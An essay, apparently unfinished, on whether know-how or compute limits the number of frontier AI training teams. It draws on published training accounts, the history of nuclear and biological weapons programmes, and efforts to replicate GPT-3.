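# Does know-how or compute limit how many teams can train frontier AI models?

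## The claim and what a frontier training team has to know

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable models of its time. Training one takes computing power, money, data, and people who know how to turn these into a working model. Their know-how is much harder to measure than chips or money. One explanation for the small number of teams near the frontier is that very few people know enough.

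Suppose that a large company outside the AI industry, say a food-delivery firm, has a few billion dollars and a contract for tens of thousands of AI chips. If a shortage of chips was all that held it back, it can train a model close to the best after some delay. If it lacks know-how (all the knowledge a team needs to turn computing power into a good model), it may spend the money and end up with a mediocre one. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes a real food-delivery company, China's Meituan, that released LongCat 2.0, a model trained entirely on Chinese chips, in June 2026. By the end of that month the model was in the top three on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, although popularity there depends on price as well as quality.

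The number of organisations that can train frontier models matters because some of them publish open weights, which are trained model parameters that anyone can download and run. Nobody can recall weights once they are published, so one developer can make a dangerous model available even if all the others hold theirs back. The releaser pool is the set of organisations that can train a frontier-capable model and are in a position to publish its weights.

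### Who counts as frontier-capable

A team is frontier-capable if it can train, in its own run, a model no more than about a year behind the best public one. Training a new model partly on text produced by a rival's model counts, but adapting someone else's model does not.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index to compare models over time. On 3 December 2026, the best public model on that index was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, matched a level that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. All three developers are comfortably within a year of the leader, and so qualify as frontier teams. OpenAI and Google, which Gul puts with Anthropic at the front of the American field, also qualify, as do several other Chinese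 labs. Gul writes of "dozens" of Chinese companies with competitive models, but maintaining a model family is easier than staying within a year of the leader.

The margin by which the followers qualify depends on the benchmark. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag by roughly 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. When the gap was 14 months, no Chinese lab would have met the definition.

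### How large a training run is

A language model is a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which training adjusts so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a body of text. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, in the run that produces the model. A simple rule gives a good approximation:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

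The six is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. The model's prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. One example is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open-weight model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek. According to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it is a "mixture of experts", which means it uses only some of its parameters on any one token, in this case 49 billion out of 1.6 trillion. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, so the run took about 6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

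That figure leaves out research compute, the computing power used for experiments and failed runs. This can be the larger expense. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. The figure also doesn't measure compute efficiency, which is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute and is where know-how mostly has its effect.

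### One training project, step by step

Two teams have published unusually frank accounts of training a model. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, trained SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters. *No Second Run* (2026) describes how a newly formed team at SII and Xinxu AI trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts in three months. By the rule above, each run took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a fiftieth as much as DeepSeek's run. The accounts show what kinds of things go wrong in training, but more things probably go wrong at the frontier.

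The work begins with the data mixture, the share of the training text that comes from web pages, code, mathematics and so on. Good public datasets exist. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of code-writing models, notes that Ai2, a non-profit lab, released the full training data of its Olmo 3 model. Commercial labs disclose less. *DeepSeek-V4*, for example, lists the categories in its corpus but not their proportions. Published advice also does not always work for another team's model. Hugging Face started with 25% code because earlier research recommended it, saw scores on English-language tests fall, and settled on 10%. In past projects, its engineers had also tried automated methods for choosing the mixture, which did no better than careful manual trial and error.

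Trial and error here means ablations, which are short, cheap training runs that change one thing at a time. The basic method and good starting points are public. Moonshot, for example, built Kimi K2 on the architecture of DeepSeek-V3 and so benefited from years of other people's debugging. The exact settings also matter less than an outsider might expect, since a wide range gives nearly the same performance. The hard part is choosing which experiments to run, since no team can afford them all, and knowing how far to trust the results. At 1 billion parameters, Hugging Face found that Muon, a newer optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters), beat the standard one. At 3 billion, training with Muon broke down more often. The engineers suspected a bug elsewhere but never confirmed it, and went back to the standard optimiser. *No Second Run* argues more generally that once a question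 involves the architecture, the data and the infrastructure together, a test run good enough to settle it costs as much as the real run.

The full-scale run comes next. SmolLM3's ran on 384 chips, and its speed collapsed within hours because the storage system was evicting parts of the dataset. After the engineers fixed that, the speed still dropped, because the program that fed data to the chips built an index that grew with the planned length of the run. No short experiment had exposed this problem. They replaced the program and relaunched. About 1 trillion tokens into a planned 11 trillion, they noticed that the model was doing worse than its smaller predecessor had at the same point. A single line of code had given the same random seed to chips that each held a different part of the model, so parts of the network started out correlated. They restarted from the beginning.

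The bug didn't show up in the training loss, the running measure of prediction error. The engineers knew something was wrong because they had saved intermediate versions of their previous model to compare against, and they found the cause within a day because they had already tested nearly everything else. A first-time team would have had no previous model of its own for comparison, and could well have finished the run with a disappointing result and never learned why.

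Keeping thousands of chips running is a separate, well-documented problem. Among the worst faults is silent data corruption, in which a chip returns a wrong number without an error message. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that Meta traced six unplanned interruptions to such faults in 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 chips, and that Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini. The standard remedy, which *MoFa* (2025) describes, is to save the state of the run at intervals and resume from the last good copy. Operators now publish their experience in some detail, as in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) and *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), which analyses failures on a cluster of 504 chips. Teams still learn things in practice that depend on their particular cluster. Hugging Face, for example, began keeping a spare machine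 with the whole dataset already on it because copying the data to a replacement took an hour and a half.

Runs also go wrong mathematically, when the loss jumps suddenly and sometimes does not come back down. This happened with DeepSeek's V4, and returning to an earlier saved state helped only for a while. DeepSeek's engineers traced the jumps to extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers. They fixed the problem by using slightly older parameters to choose which experts handle a token, and by capping the extreme values. *DeepSeek-V4* describes both fixes fully but says that nobody has a complete theory of why they work. Another lab can copy them, but it will struggle to work out when they will stop working unless it has people who have dealt with the same kind of problem before.

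After this "pretraining", the model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training usually starts with examples of good answers and goes on to reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, receives a score, and shifts towards whatever scored well. The main algorithms are public, though Hugging Face warns that tiny implementation mistakes can waste days of compute. Teams also need practice tasks and ways to grade them, and Epoch AI expects that labs trying to catch up will have to build much of this themselves. Nathan Lambert reports in *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)* that the team behind Tülu 3, an open post-training project at Ai2, evaluated about 1,000 versions of its models over four to five months, using 100 to 600 chips at a time.

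Teams need evaluation throughout training, and the results are easy to misread. In *No Second Run*, the model's average score stayed near 61 between 4.1 and 7 trillion tokens, but when the team gave each saved version the same brief post-training, the scores rose over that stretch from 65.3 to 66.8. A team with only the first set of scores might have stopped training or changed the recipe. (The tests were not repeated with different random seeds, so small differences between neighbouring versions mean little.) Hugging Face's engineers chatted with their model and found a serious bug that had not shown up in the benchmark scores. Their data-processing code had deleted every system message, the standing instructions that tell an assistant how to behave, from the post-training data.

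### Secret, tacit and shared knowledge

Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer, writes in the abstract of a lecture, *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, that most of the decisions that mattered "never make it into the final paper". They are missing for more than one reason, and those reasons have different consequences.

Explicit knowledge is knowledge in words, formulas, code or drawings, which people can copy without meeting its author. Tacit knowledge is skill and judgement that people gain through practice and that is unwritten or hard to write down. The idea comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962), "There are things that we know but cannot tell." His example was riding a bicycle, since most riders cannot say how they keep their balance.

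Much of what frontier labs know could easily be written down and is only kept secret. The proportions of DeepSeek's data mixture would fit on one page, and a single leak would give them to everyone. The random-seed bug is now public, so readers of the Playbook don't need to rediscover it. Judging whether a flat curve is a real plateau, or which of fifty possible experiments should get the chips, is closer to riding the bicycle, a skill that is hard to teach in writing. Labs gain this kind of knowledge mainly by hiring people who have it, or those people leave to found a new company, called a spinout. Otherwise a team has to develop it through practice, for instance by replication, which means building a model from scratch to match one already known to exist.

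Some know-how is spread across people and teams. In the *No Second Run* project, a fault appeared in the metrics that the training team watched, but its cause was an infrastructure change that interacted with the optimiser settings. According to the report, no single team could have found it alone. Lambert makes a similar point about management: organisations that fail to produce strong models can still do plenty of good research on the parts, but they fail by "not being able to put it together". If that is right, hiring a few stars helps less than their salaries suggest. However, the *No Second Run* team was newly formed and still produced a base model that outperformed Qwen3-30B-A3B, an established model of the same size. A new team can consist of experienced people, so this is evidence about how fast an organisation can learn to work together, not about complete beginners.

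### What it means for know-how to be the limit

Training a model takes both compute and know-how. People disagree about which is the binding constraint, meaning the input that limits the result so much that adding more of the others would change little. If a company doubles its chips and its models barely improve, chips were not its binding constraint.

People who train models give different answers, partly because their projects differ. For projects like Tülu 3, Lambert ranks compute first and the supply of people willing to grind through one data experiment after another second. Tülu 3 consisted of hundreds of short experiments, and more chips allowed the team to run more of them. *No Second Run* identifies the bottleneck as "institutional memory", a record of what the team tried, what failed and why. It describes a single long run that the team could not repeat, where the waste came from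 investigating problems somebody had already solved. The team had also built a system for storing such records, which gave it some reason to stress their value. The constraint can also depend on the organisation. A university group with excellent researchers and 100 chips needs more chips, while the food-delivery firm with 50,000 may lack the people and know-how to use them.

Know-how and compute are also partly interchangeable, which makes the question harder to settle. Research compute is largely used to gain know-how. For example, a team that doesn't know which data mixture works can find out by testing twenty. A rich newcomer may therefore be able to make up for missing know-how by buying more compute for experiments, provided it has people who can interpret the results.

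People often conflate three claims about know-how. One is that know-how limits who leads. Epoch AI's essay argues against this, on the grounds that compute is the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier and that clever methods probably can't make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. But the essay is about labs that have skill and lack chips, so it doesn't show how the food-delivery firm, which has chips but lacks skill, would fare.

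The much weaker claim that know-how limits who can train a large model at all already looks doubtful. Hugging Face's engineers estimated in 2025 that two or three people with enough compute could pretrain a model like Llama 3, which Meta had released the year before. They were presumably picturing people like themselves, but that is still a very small team.

The number of frontier-capable teams depends on a claim between these, that know-how limits who can follow the leader within a year. Following is easier than leading. Lambert estimates that pushing the frontier takes ten times the resources of repeating well-documented work, and that two to four focused engineers could now apply methods that took Tülu 3's team of more than twenty to develop. A follower also has up to a year to learn from papers, the leader's departing employees and the outputs of the leader's model. Know-how keeps the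 number of followers small only if they can't learn something essential from any of these sources, and rediscovering it is too slow or too expensive.

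## Evidence from nuclear and biological weapons programmes

Weapons programmes are a good place to check whether missing know-how can hold back a rich and determined government that is trying to repeat what another has done. Since 1945 every government has known that a nuclear bomb is possible. Several have made building one a top priority, and at least two set out to copy an American design.

### The argument that bomb design depends on tacit knowledge

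The best-known argument that a lack of know-how can hold back a weapons programme comes from two Edinburgh sociologists, Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, in a 1995 journal article that is also a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*. They argue that physics and drawings do not fully settle how a particular device will behave, so designers have to rely on judgement. People acquire that judgement by working beside experienced designers and seeing how their predictions turn out in tests. On this account, a country without such people has to develop the judgement for itself, even if it has the drawings, and ends up partly reinventing the bomb. If every designer retired without training a successor, the skill would vanish and the bomb would be "uninvented". The article became famous for this second claim, because most strategists believed uninvention could never happen, but the claim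 about reinvention matters more for AI.

The growth of Los Alamos, the American wartime laboratory, is part of the evidence. When it opened in 1943, its physicists already had the basic idea of the bomb and most of the nuclear physics. Robert Oppenheimer, its future director, had written a year earlier that three experienced men and perhaps as many younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Some of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on the site, but the physicists had also dismissed many hard engineering problems as details.

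That history shows that nuclear physics was not enough, but it doesn't establish that the missing knowledge was tacit. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that Los Alamos may simply have needed explicit knowledge from other fields, such as metallurgy, though they think the historical evidence is against this explanation.

They also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories. By the late 1980s, American designers had simulation programs of up to a million lines and access to the fastest computers in the world, but they still did not trust the programs' predictions alone. They considered a prediction "pretty good" if the explosive yield came within 25% of it. One designer had tried to write a classified textbook of weapons design and failed because the subject was "too dynamic". The interviewees thought that a newcomer with a background in the relevant physics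 needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One estimated that the country had about fifty good designers, and another estimated about seventy. Senior colleagues reviewed every design, and one designer told the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson that perhaps one proposal in twenty reached a full test.

Many of the people MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed had a motive to stress judgement, because they opposed a ban on nuclear testing and could argue that weapons would become unreliable without designers who had learned from tests. However, neither the minority who favoured a ban nor the computing specialists, who had some reason to promote their own programs, denied the role of tacit knowledge. A more serious problem is that nearly all the interviewees had worked on highly refined weapons with little margin for error, and MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that simpler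 designs are more forgiving. The interviews are therefore good evidence about what a leading weapons programme needs, but weaker evidence about what a later programme needs to build a simpler weapon.

### How long the followers took

The spread of the bomb bears more directly on following. The dates in this table come from MacKenzie and Spinardi's chronology.

| Programme | Start | First test | Years | Tried to copy an earlier design? | Had staff from an earlier programme? |
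|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Yes | No |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | No | No |

Every follower took longer than the original programme, even the Soviet Union, which had extensive documents on the American work. Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist spying for the Soviets, gave them a detailed description of the American device. In *Notes on Dark Sun*, a set of extracts from a history of the hydrogen bomb, a Soviet physicist recalls finding about 10,000 pages of reports, most of them American, in the intelligence service's safes. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, had to justify asking for 70 people, but ended up needing many times that number. He later said that his staff had to repeat all the American calculations and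 experiments anyway.

Besides documents, Britain had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos as members of its wartime mission. Some of them helped write a manual from memory that was supposed to save Britain from repeating the work. The first plans for a British atomic research establishment, including reactors, assumed fewer than 400 staff. By early 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working on weapons. By then the team had also changed the design it had intended to copy.

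The British experience is a reason to doubt that a rich company can become a frontier lab by hiring twenty people from one. The veterans knew what the finished product was like, but each had seen only part of the work of making it. But Britain had other problems as well. It had less money for producing nuclear material, and other government bodies were slow to release skilled staff.

Pakistan is a more recent example. American officials said that China had given it a complete, tested nuclear weapon design, and that Pakistani engineers still needed several years to master it.

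All these durations are hard to interpret. Each country had to produce its own nuclear material as well as design a weapon, and nobody knows how long the design alone would have taken. The programmes also differed in urgency and budget. For these reasons, MacKenzie and Spinardi decline to estimate the delay. They also report that the foreign programmes' first tests all seem to have worked, which fits poorly with their argument.

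The hydrogen bomb is another awkward case. The United States took seven years to get from its first atomic test to its first hydrogen test, while the Soviet Union took four, Britain five, China three and France eight. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest that tacit knowledge mattered less for this step. Each country probably also benefited from having an experienced organisation by then and knowing that a hydrogen bomb could be built. An AI company that has already trained a decent model is arguably more like China in 1964, when it first tested an atomic bomb, than China in 1955, when its weapons programme began.

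MacKenzie and Spinardi thought that the skill might die out after a gap of about two generations, and that an end to nuclear testing could unintentionally begin this loss. Older staff recalled that during a three-year pause in testing that began in 1958, confidence in the computer programs grew as senior people left. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, includes the erosion of tacit knowledge among the changes that would make disarmament hard to reverse. This has little bearing on AI while many labs are constantly training new models, although a single lab could lose its skill if a whole team left.

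### Slower, but seldom stopped

In *The Less Apparent Component*, published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* in 2013, Michael Dennis reviews much of the same history and reaches a more modest conclusion. He argues that a lack of tacit knowledge, which he calls a "show slower" and not a "show stopper", is unlikely to stop a programme but makes early failures more common, raises costs and delays the result.

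Dennis's best example is the second US nuclear weapons laboratory, which opened at Livermore, California, in 1952. Its cleared staff could read everything that Los Alamos had written, but its first two tests failed and its third was a disappointment. Dennis attributes these results to missing skill, but he also notes that the laboratory had chosen to be different and was trying novel materials and techniques. The failures were therefore partly due to novelty, and a team that only imitated Los Alamos might have done better.

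Dennis also points out that tacit knowledge often doesn't stay tacit. This matters for AI because a skill that only a few people have in one decade can become a standard product in the next. In the 1930s, laboratories often could not build a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, without somebody who had worked with its inventor at Berkeley. When PCR, the standard method of copying DNA, was new, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands". Today laboratories buy a PCR machine and train people to use it.

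Iraq's nuclear weapons programme began in the mid-1970s. It had money, computers, a large trained workforce and a good collection of published research, and it bought much of its specialised machinery from Western companies. By 1991 it still had no bomb. One assessment that MacKenzie and Spinardi quote calls the "lack of skilled personnel" its Achilles heel. Iraq is probably the closest parallel in weapons history to the food-delivery firm with 50,000 chips. An Israeli air raid in 1981 complicates the comparison, because it destroyed Iraq's easier route to nuclear material and left it with a harder one.

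States with successful weapons programmes mostly developed their own experts. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments feared that its unemployed weapons scientists would work for hostile regimes. Carrigan (2007) reports in *Learning to build the bomb* that no mass exodus happened, though Dennis mentions a former Soviet scientist who apparently helped Iran. Successful programmes almost never recruited foreigners for important work. In their early years, they sent their own scientists abroad, often to civilian nuclear laboratories, and then brought them home. For example, five South African laboratory heads had trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States.

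General training of this kind leaves gaps that a team has to fill through practice. Iranian engineers had plenty of documents about centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, but they lost a significant number of the machines before they traced the fault to how technicians were handling the parts. Carrigan uses this example to show how much tacit knowledge matters. But she estimates that the mistake probably delayed the Iranians by only weeks, so a competent team can sometimes pick up missing know-how fairly quickly.

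### Biological programmes and the cost of bad management

Biological weapons programmes are supposed to be cheap and easy, whereas nuclear ones are expensive even when they go well, so the failures of biological programmes may be better evidence about the role of know-how. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University has studied biological programmes through archives and interviews with former Soviet and American weapons scientists. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argues that a programme can have the right information and experts and still fail, because success also depends on how its managers organise the work. Her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) compares the programmes of the United States, the Soviet Union, Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo.

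*Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016) reviews the book and summarises its cases. The United States spent almost three decades on its programme and built everything needed for research, production and testing, but never got a weapon that suited its armed forces. The programme was poorly coordinated, had low priority and was repeatedly reorganised. The Soviet Union spent more and also fell short of its aims. Both countries suffered long delays and repeated failures when they moved work from one site or team to another. Aum Shinrikyo also lost know-how when it moved from Tokyo to a more secluded site. Iraq pushed out professional scientists in favour of party loyalists.

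Secrecy also harmed the Soviet programme, because leaders kept scientists at different institutes apart and people who could have solved each other's problems seldom met. Leaders also placed security agents in the laboratories to report on progress. According to the Arms Control Association's *Playing Offense and Defense on Biological Weapons* (2015), another review of the book, former staff described colleagues who invented results to avoid punishment. One director did better by shielding his facility from political pressure and letting his scientists talk to each other.

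According to Eden and colleagues, Kathleen Vogel argues in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013) that analysts of weapons threats tend to focus on the technology and neglect the social conditions in which people develop skills and pass them on. Analysts of AI who count only chips could make the same mistake. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has worked closely with Vogel, makes a related point about documents, citing a virology study that took ten years to prepare and four to carry out but was published as an eight-page article.

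The political scientist Jacques Hymans, one of the roundtable's reviewers, admires the book but notes that it never says exactly what would count as success. The Soviet programme missed its military goals, but it produced enormous quantities of dangerous material, and an accident at one of its plants might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been blowing the other way. It is hard to explain how the programme achieved so much if it was as badly run as the book says. Hymans suspects that the programme was so large and fragmented that its scientists could partly escape Moscow's control.

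The comparison with the United States further complicates the picture, because American scientists could exchange ideas freely inside and outside their laboratories, yet by most measures they delivered less than Soviet scientists. According to the Arms Control Association review, American facilities often lacked people who could turn research into a finished product, while Soviet ones had them. Nathan Lambert makes a similar complaint about AI organisations. The cases strongly suggest that organisation matters, but they don't reliably show how to organise a programme well.

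Hymans's objection also applies to AI. A team two years behind the leader counts as a failure under the definition of frontier-capable, but its model could still be dangerous.

### Small teams that needed little help

In 1964 the Livermore laboratory ran an experiment that appears to directly refute MacKenzie and Spinardi. American officials wanted to know which country would be the "nth" to get the bomb, and whether a small one could design it from public sources. According to *Nth Country Experiment*, an encyclopedia-style account, the laboratory first hired two young physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, and Robert Selden joined later. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) says that the laboratory wanted people who knew nothing about weapons. The physicists started in a university library and worked part-time for about three years.

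They finished a design in 1967. A weapons designer eventually told them that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima. According to the National Security Archive, which has published the declassified records, the official conclusion was that a government with limited resources could develop a "credible" weapon. But nobody built the device, and the Archive wrote in its 2003 account of the project that it would have matched Hiroshima only "if constructed and tested".

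The experiment is strong evidence that able physicists can produce a basic design without an apprenticeship. But they had some help when they wanted to run a test. They described the test in writing, and an intermediary took the description to anonymous bomb designers, who calculated the result and sent it back. A small country would have had to get those answers from its own laboratories. The project also stopped before manufacturing, where most of the Soviet and British difficulties began. Nautilus concludes that scientific know-how was not the limiting factor, which is true of the design but goes too far for a whole programme. The AI equivalent would be three clever graduates writing a good plan for a training run while engineers at a leading lab told them how each experiment would come out.

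The history of the gas centrifuge is stronger evidence against the tacit-knowledge view, because it concerns machines that people built and ran. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, studied how some twenty countries developed centrifuges. Kemp (2014) concludes in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that nearly all states could make the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign assistance or materials that exporters can control. Milan (2025), in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, quotes his estimate that "a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians" could build a plant big enough for one bomb a year. MIT News reports his finding that existing export policies would not have stopped past programmes. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that he thinks it "misguided" to believe that most countries can get the bomb only if they can import the equipment.

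Kemp's finding is compatible with Carrigan's, because a country can send people abroad for a general education in nuclear engineering and still work out the centrifuge at home. Kemp's finding is evidence against the idea that the specific skill has to be taught in person. But his claim is about a basic centrifuge, which was good enough for the purpose. We can infer little from it about how long the same small teams would have needed to match the best centrifuges of their day.

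Kemp also argues that if nearly every state could do this and only nine have nuclear weapons, most of the others must have decided against it. He suggests that policy should pay more attention to why states want the bomb. Similarly, there may be few frontier AI teams partly because few companies think a frontier model is worth what it costs. Counting the existing teams doesn't show whether other companies were unable to train such a model or never tried.

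### Nuclear material and chips

The standard reply to MacKenzie and Spinardi is that design skill hardly matters, because the real barrier is getting the enriched uranium or plutonium. The physicist Eugene Wigner made this argument before the first bomb was built, when he advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because the rest would be easy once the material was available. The rest was not easy, but most of the effort did go into the material. Building the plutonium reactors took 45,000 workers at its peak, fifteen times the technical staff of Los Alamos. *Nth Country Experiment* states that basic design questions have not seriously delayed any programme since the very first ones. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves regard control of the material as the key part of efforts to stop the bomb from spreading. In a 1995 newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they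 conceded that people willing to take shortcuts might assemble a crude device reasonably quickly.

Of the features of the weapons case, the physical bottleneck applies best to AI. Few companies can make advanced chips, which account for much of the cost, and governments can restrict their sale. This supports Epoch AI's view that compute is the main factor in who can compete.

The nuclear comparison carries over to AI imperfectly, however. Nobody openly sells weapons material, so states have had to learn how to produce it, which takes a great deal of know-how. Much of the skill that Iraq lacked was of this kind. The material barrier is therefore partly a skill barrier, in enrichment rather than weapon design. AI companies can buy or rent chips, and so benefit from the chipmaker's tacit knowledge without having to acquire it. For a company that is free to buy, the physical barrier is mostly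 a matter of money and waiting. A Chinese lab cut off from the best foreign chips is more like Iraq, except that it has domestic suppliers working on the problem. Meituan could train LongCat 2.0 on Chinese chips because other companies had learned how to make them.

Chips are also easier to do without than bomb material, up to a point. A lab with half the chips can train for longer or accept a somewhat weaker model, whereas a state with half the material for a bomb cannot build one. Better methods can also reduce a physical bottleneck. According to the passage from Kemp that Milan quotes, early uranium enrichment used nearly three times as much electricity as the city of Detroit, and by the 1960s centrifuges had "changed completely" what enrichment required. Gains in compute efficiency similarly reduce the need for chips in AI training, though less suddenly.

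### How well the comparison holds for AI training

The lesson from weapons programmes applies less well to AI mainly because software can be copied exactly. A weapons expert quoted by MacKenzie and Spinardi says that documentation was never exact enough "to ensure replication", and that plant workers learned to fill the gaps themselves. Anyone who gets a copy of a training program also gets every fix its developers made, including those they would never have thought to describe. Published training recipes now disclose many such fixes. Fuchs could pass on a description of a device but not the factory needed to make it, whereas an engineer who leaves an AI developer with the code on a memory stick could come much closer to passing on the means of making a model.

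Copied code contains the settings but often not the reasons for them, and a team needs those reasons when it changes its chips, its data or the size of its model. A follower that changes very little can put off learning them, but will probably have to eventually if it wants to keep up.

Feedback is much faster in AI as well. Nuclear tests were few and expensive, and the explosion destroyed nearby instruments. Designers complained that they saw only an overall result, which several conflicting models could explain equally well. AI engineers can record every step of a run, reload a saved version and examine it as often as they like. They can run hundreds of small experiments in a few months, as the Tülu 3 team did. It would be surprising if they needed ten years to develop good judgement, though nobody seems to have measured how long it takes. The advantage is smaller at full scale, where runs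 are few and some faults stay hidden for a long time, as Hugging Face's random-seed bug did.

The consequences of a failed trial follow a similar pattern. Livermore's first test was so weak that it left the tower standing, and the laboratory only began to win trust as a weapons designer in 1956, four years after it opened. When Hugging Face restarted its run, it lost about 9% of the planned training and could carry on the same month. Losing the same share of a frontier run costs far more, and a failure discovered only at the end could put a start-up out of business if it had money for just one run. A very rich company can fail several times, so in this respect the weapons lesson still applies to poorer newcomers but hardly at all to the richest ones.

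Weapons programmes hid their work from the outside world and often from their own staff. AI labs keep secrets from competitors, but they advertise for staff, and their employees can usually resign and join a rival or start a company. MacKenzie and Spinardi conceded that a bomb programme could pick up relevant skills from nuclear power and conventional explosives work. AI labs can also draw on a very large civilian field, since universities, open-source projects and ordinary software companies teach much of the job. The barriers that kept Soviet weapons scientists apart are therefore mostly absent in AI, which makes the lesson about secrecy weaker. That lesson would apply somewhat more if labs started to divide their work into sealed compartments, though doing so might slow a lab down along with its rivals.

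The nuclear evidence is harder to apply to rented equipment. The closest parallel is the complete bomb-making system that the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan apparently promised to Libya. Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have used it, and thinks the country would have depended on its supplier for every skill involved. An AI company can do well while depending on its supplier in this way. If it rents a cluster, the provider's engineers replace broken machines and keep the network running, so the company needs less of that know-how itself. But it still has to work out which experiments to run and whether a disappointing result is a real limit or a bug. The lesson from Iraq, which bought good machines but lacked people who could get the best out of them, therefore still partly applies.

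The lesson about management also applies to AI, perhaps in full. The chief executive of an AI company can reorganise a team every six months, or react so badly to bad news that people stop reporting it. Staff could easily inflate benchmark scores. Bad management could be the most likely way for a company with plenty of chips and well-paid researchers to end up with a mediocre model, and from outside it would look like a shortage of talent.

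In one respect, AI followers have a harder task than the states in the table. China needed nine years to build a bomb, but the goal did not move in that time. A frontier-capable team has to stay within about a year of a leader that keeps improving, so a two-year delay, which Dennis would call a mere slowing, would exclude it. The number of such teams therefore depends on whether missing know-how delays a newcomer by weeks, as it did with the Iranian centrifuges, or by years, as it seems to have done with the British bomb. Software and fast feedback must shorten the delay, but nobody can tell from weapons history by how much.

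## Attempts to reproduce known models

Attempts to copy AI models give a more direct measure of the delay. The best-studied original is GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters that OpenAI announced in May 2020. OpenAI published the design and the main training settings, but not the weights or its training software. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a series of case studies that Ben Cottier carried out for Rethink Priorities in 2022, gives the fullest account of what other developers did next.

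### How long it took to match GPT-3

DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3, called Gopher, seven months after GPT-3 came out. The first successful attempt to replicate GPT-3 was Meta's OPT-175B, which came out after 23 months. In between, several companies built models of similar size without trying to copy GPT-3 exactly. One was AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up that had raised less than $35 million and announced its model 15 months after GPT-3.

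Neither headline figure measures how long the work took. Seven months is too short for DeepMind, which had started to scale up its language models before GPT-3 appeared. Meta's figure is far too long, because its project took only 78 days to produce a trained model, finishing by early January 2022. The project began about 17 months after GPT-3 appeared, and another four months passed between the end of training and publication. Cottier thinks that DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and chips for such a model, and mainly lacked the insight that it would be so useful. Much of the delay is therefore evidence of when companies became interested, and only weak evidence of what they knew how to do.

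Cottier's estimates for the two projects are as follows, with 90% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Project start to trained model | 92 days | 78 days |
| Compute cost of the final run | $12M ($5M–$33M) | $1.7M ($1.5M–$2.3M) |
| Total compute cost | $49M ($15M–$130M) | $6M ($4M–$10M) |

Cottier estimated the totals rather than taking them from company accounts, assuming that a project's experiments, failed runs and final run together cost two to five times as much as the final run alone. Most of the fall in cost probably came from better chips, since Meta used a generation up to six times as efficient as OpenAI's. Meta's copy was also slightly worse than GPT-3. It roughly matched GPT-3 on most tests when given no worked examples, but did worse on average when given some.

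Cottier ranks access to compute as the main obstacle for developers who wanted a model like GPT-3, and expertise in training large models as the second. One of his reasons is that compute cost about 16 times as much as salaries in a typical project, though his interval runs from 3 to 81. This is weak evidence, because a skill can be scarce even if the few people who have it take up a small part of the budget, as Cottier acknowledges. He is also 85% confident that every publicly known model of this kind in the first two years came from a machine-learning company with more than $10 million, or from a partnership with one. But these companies have both chips and experienced engineers, so their success doesn't show which of the two everybody else was missing, and the individual projects are more informative.

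### What Meta's engineers had to find out

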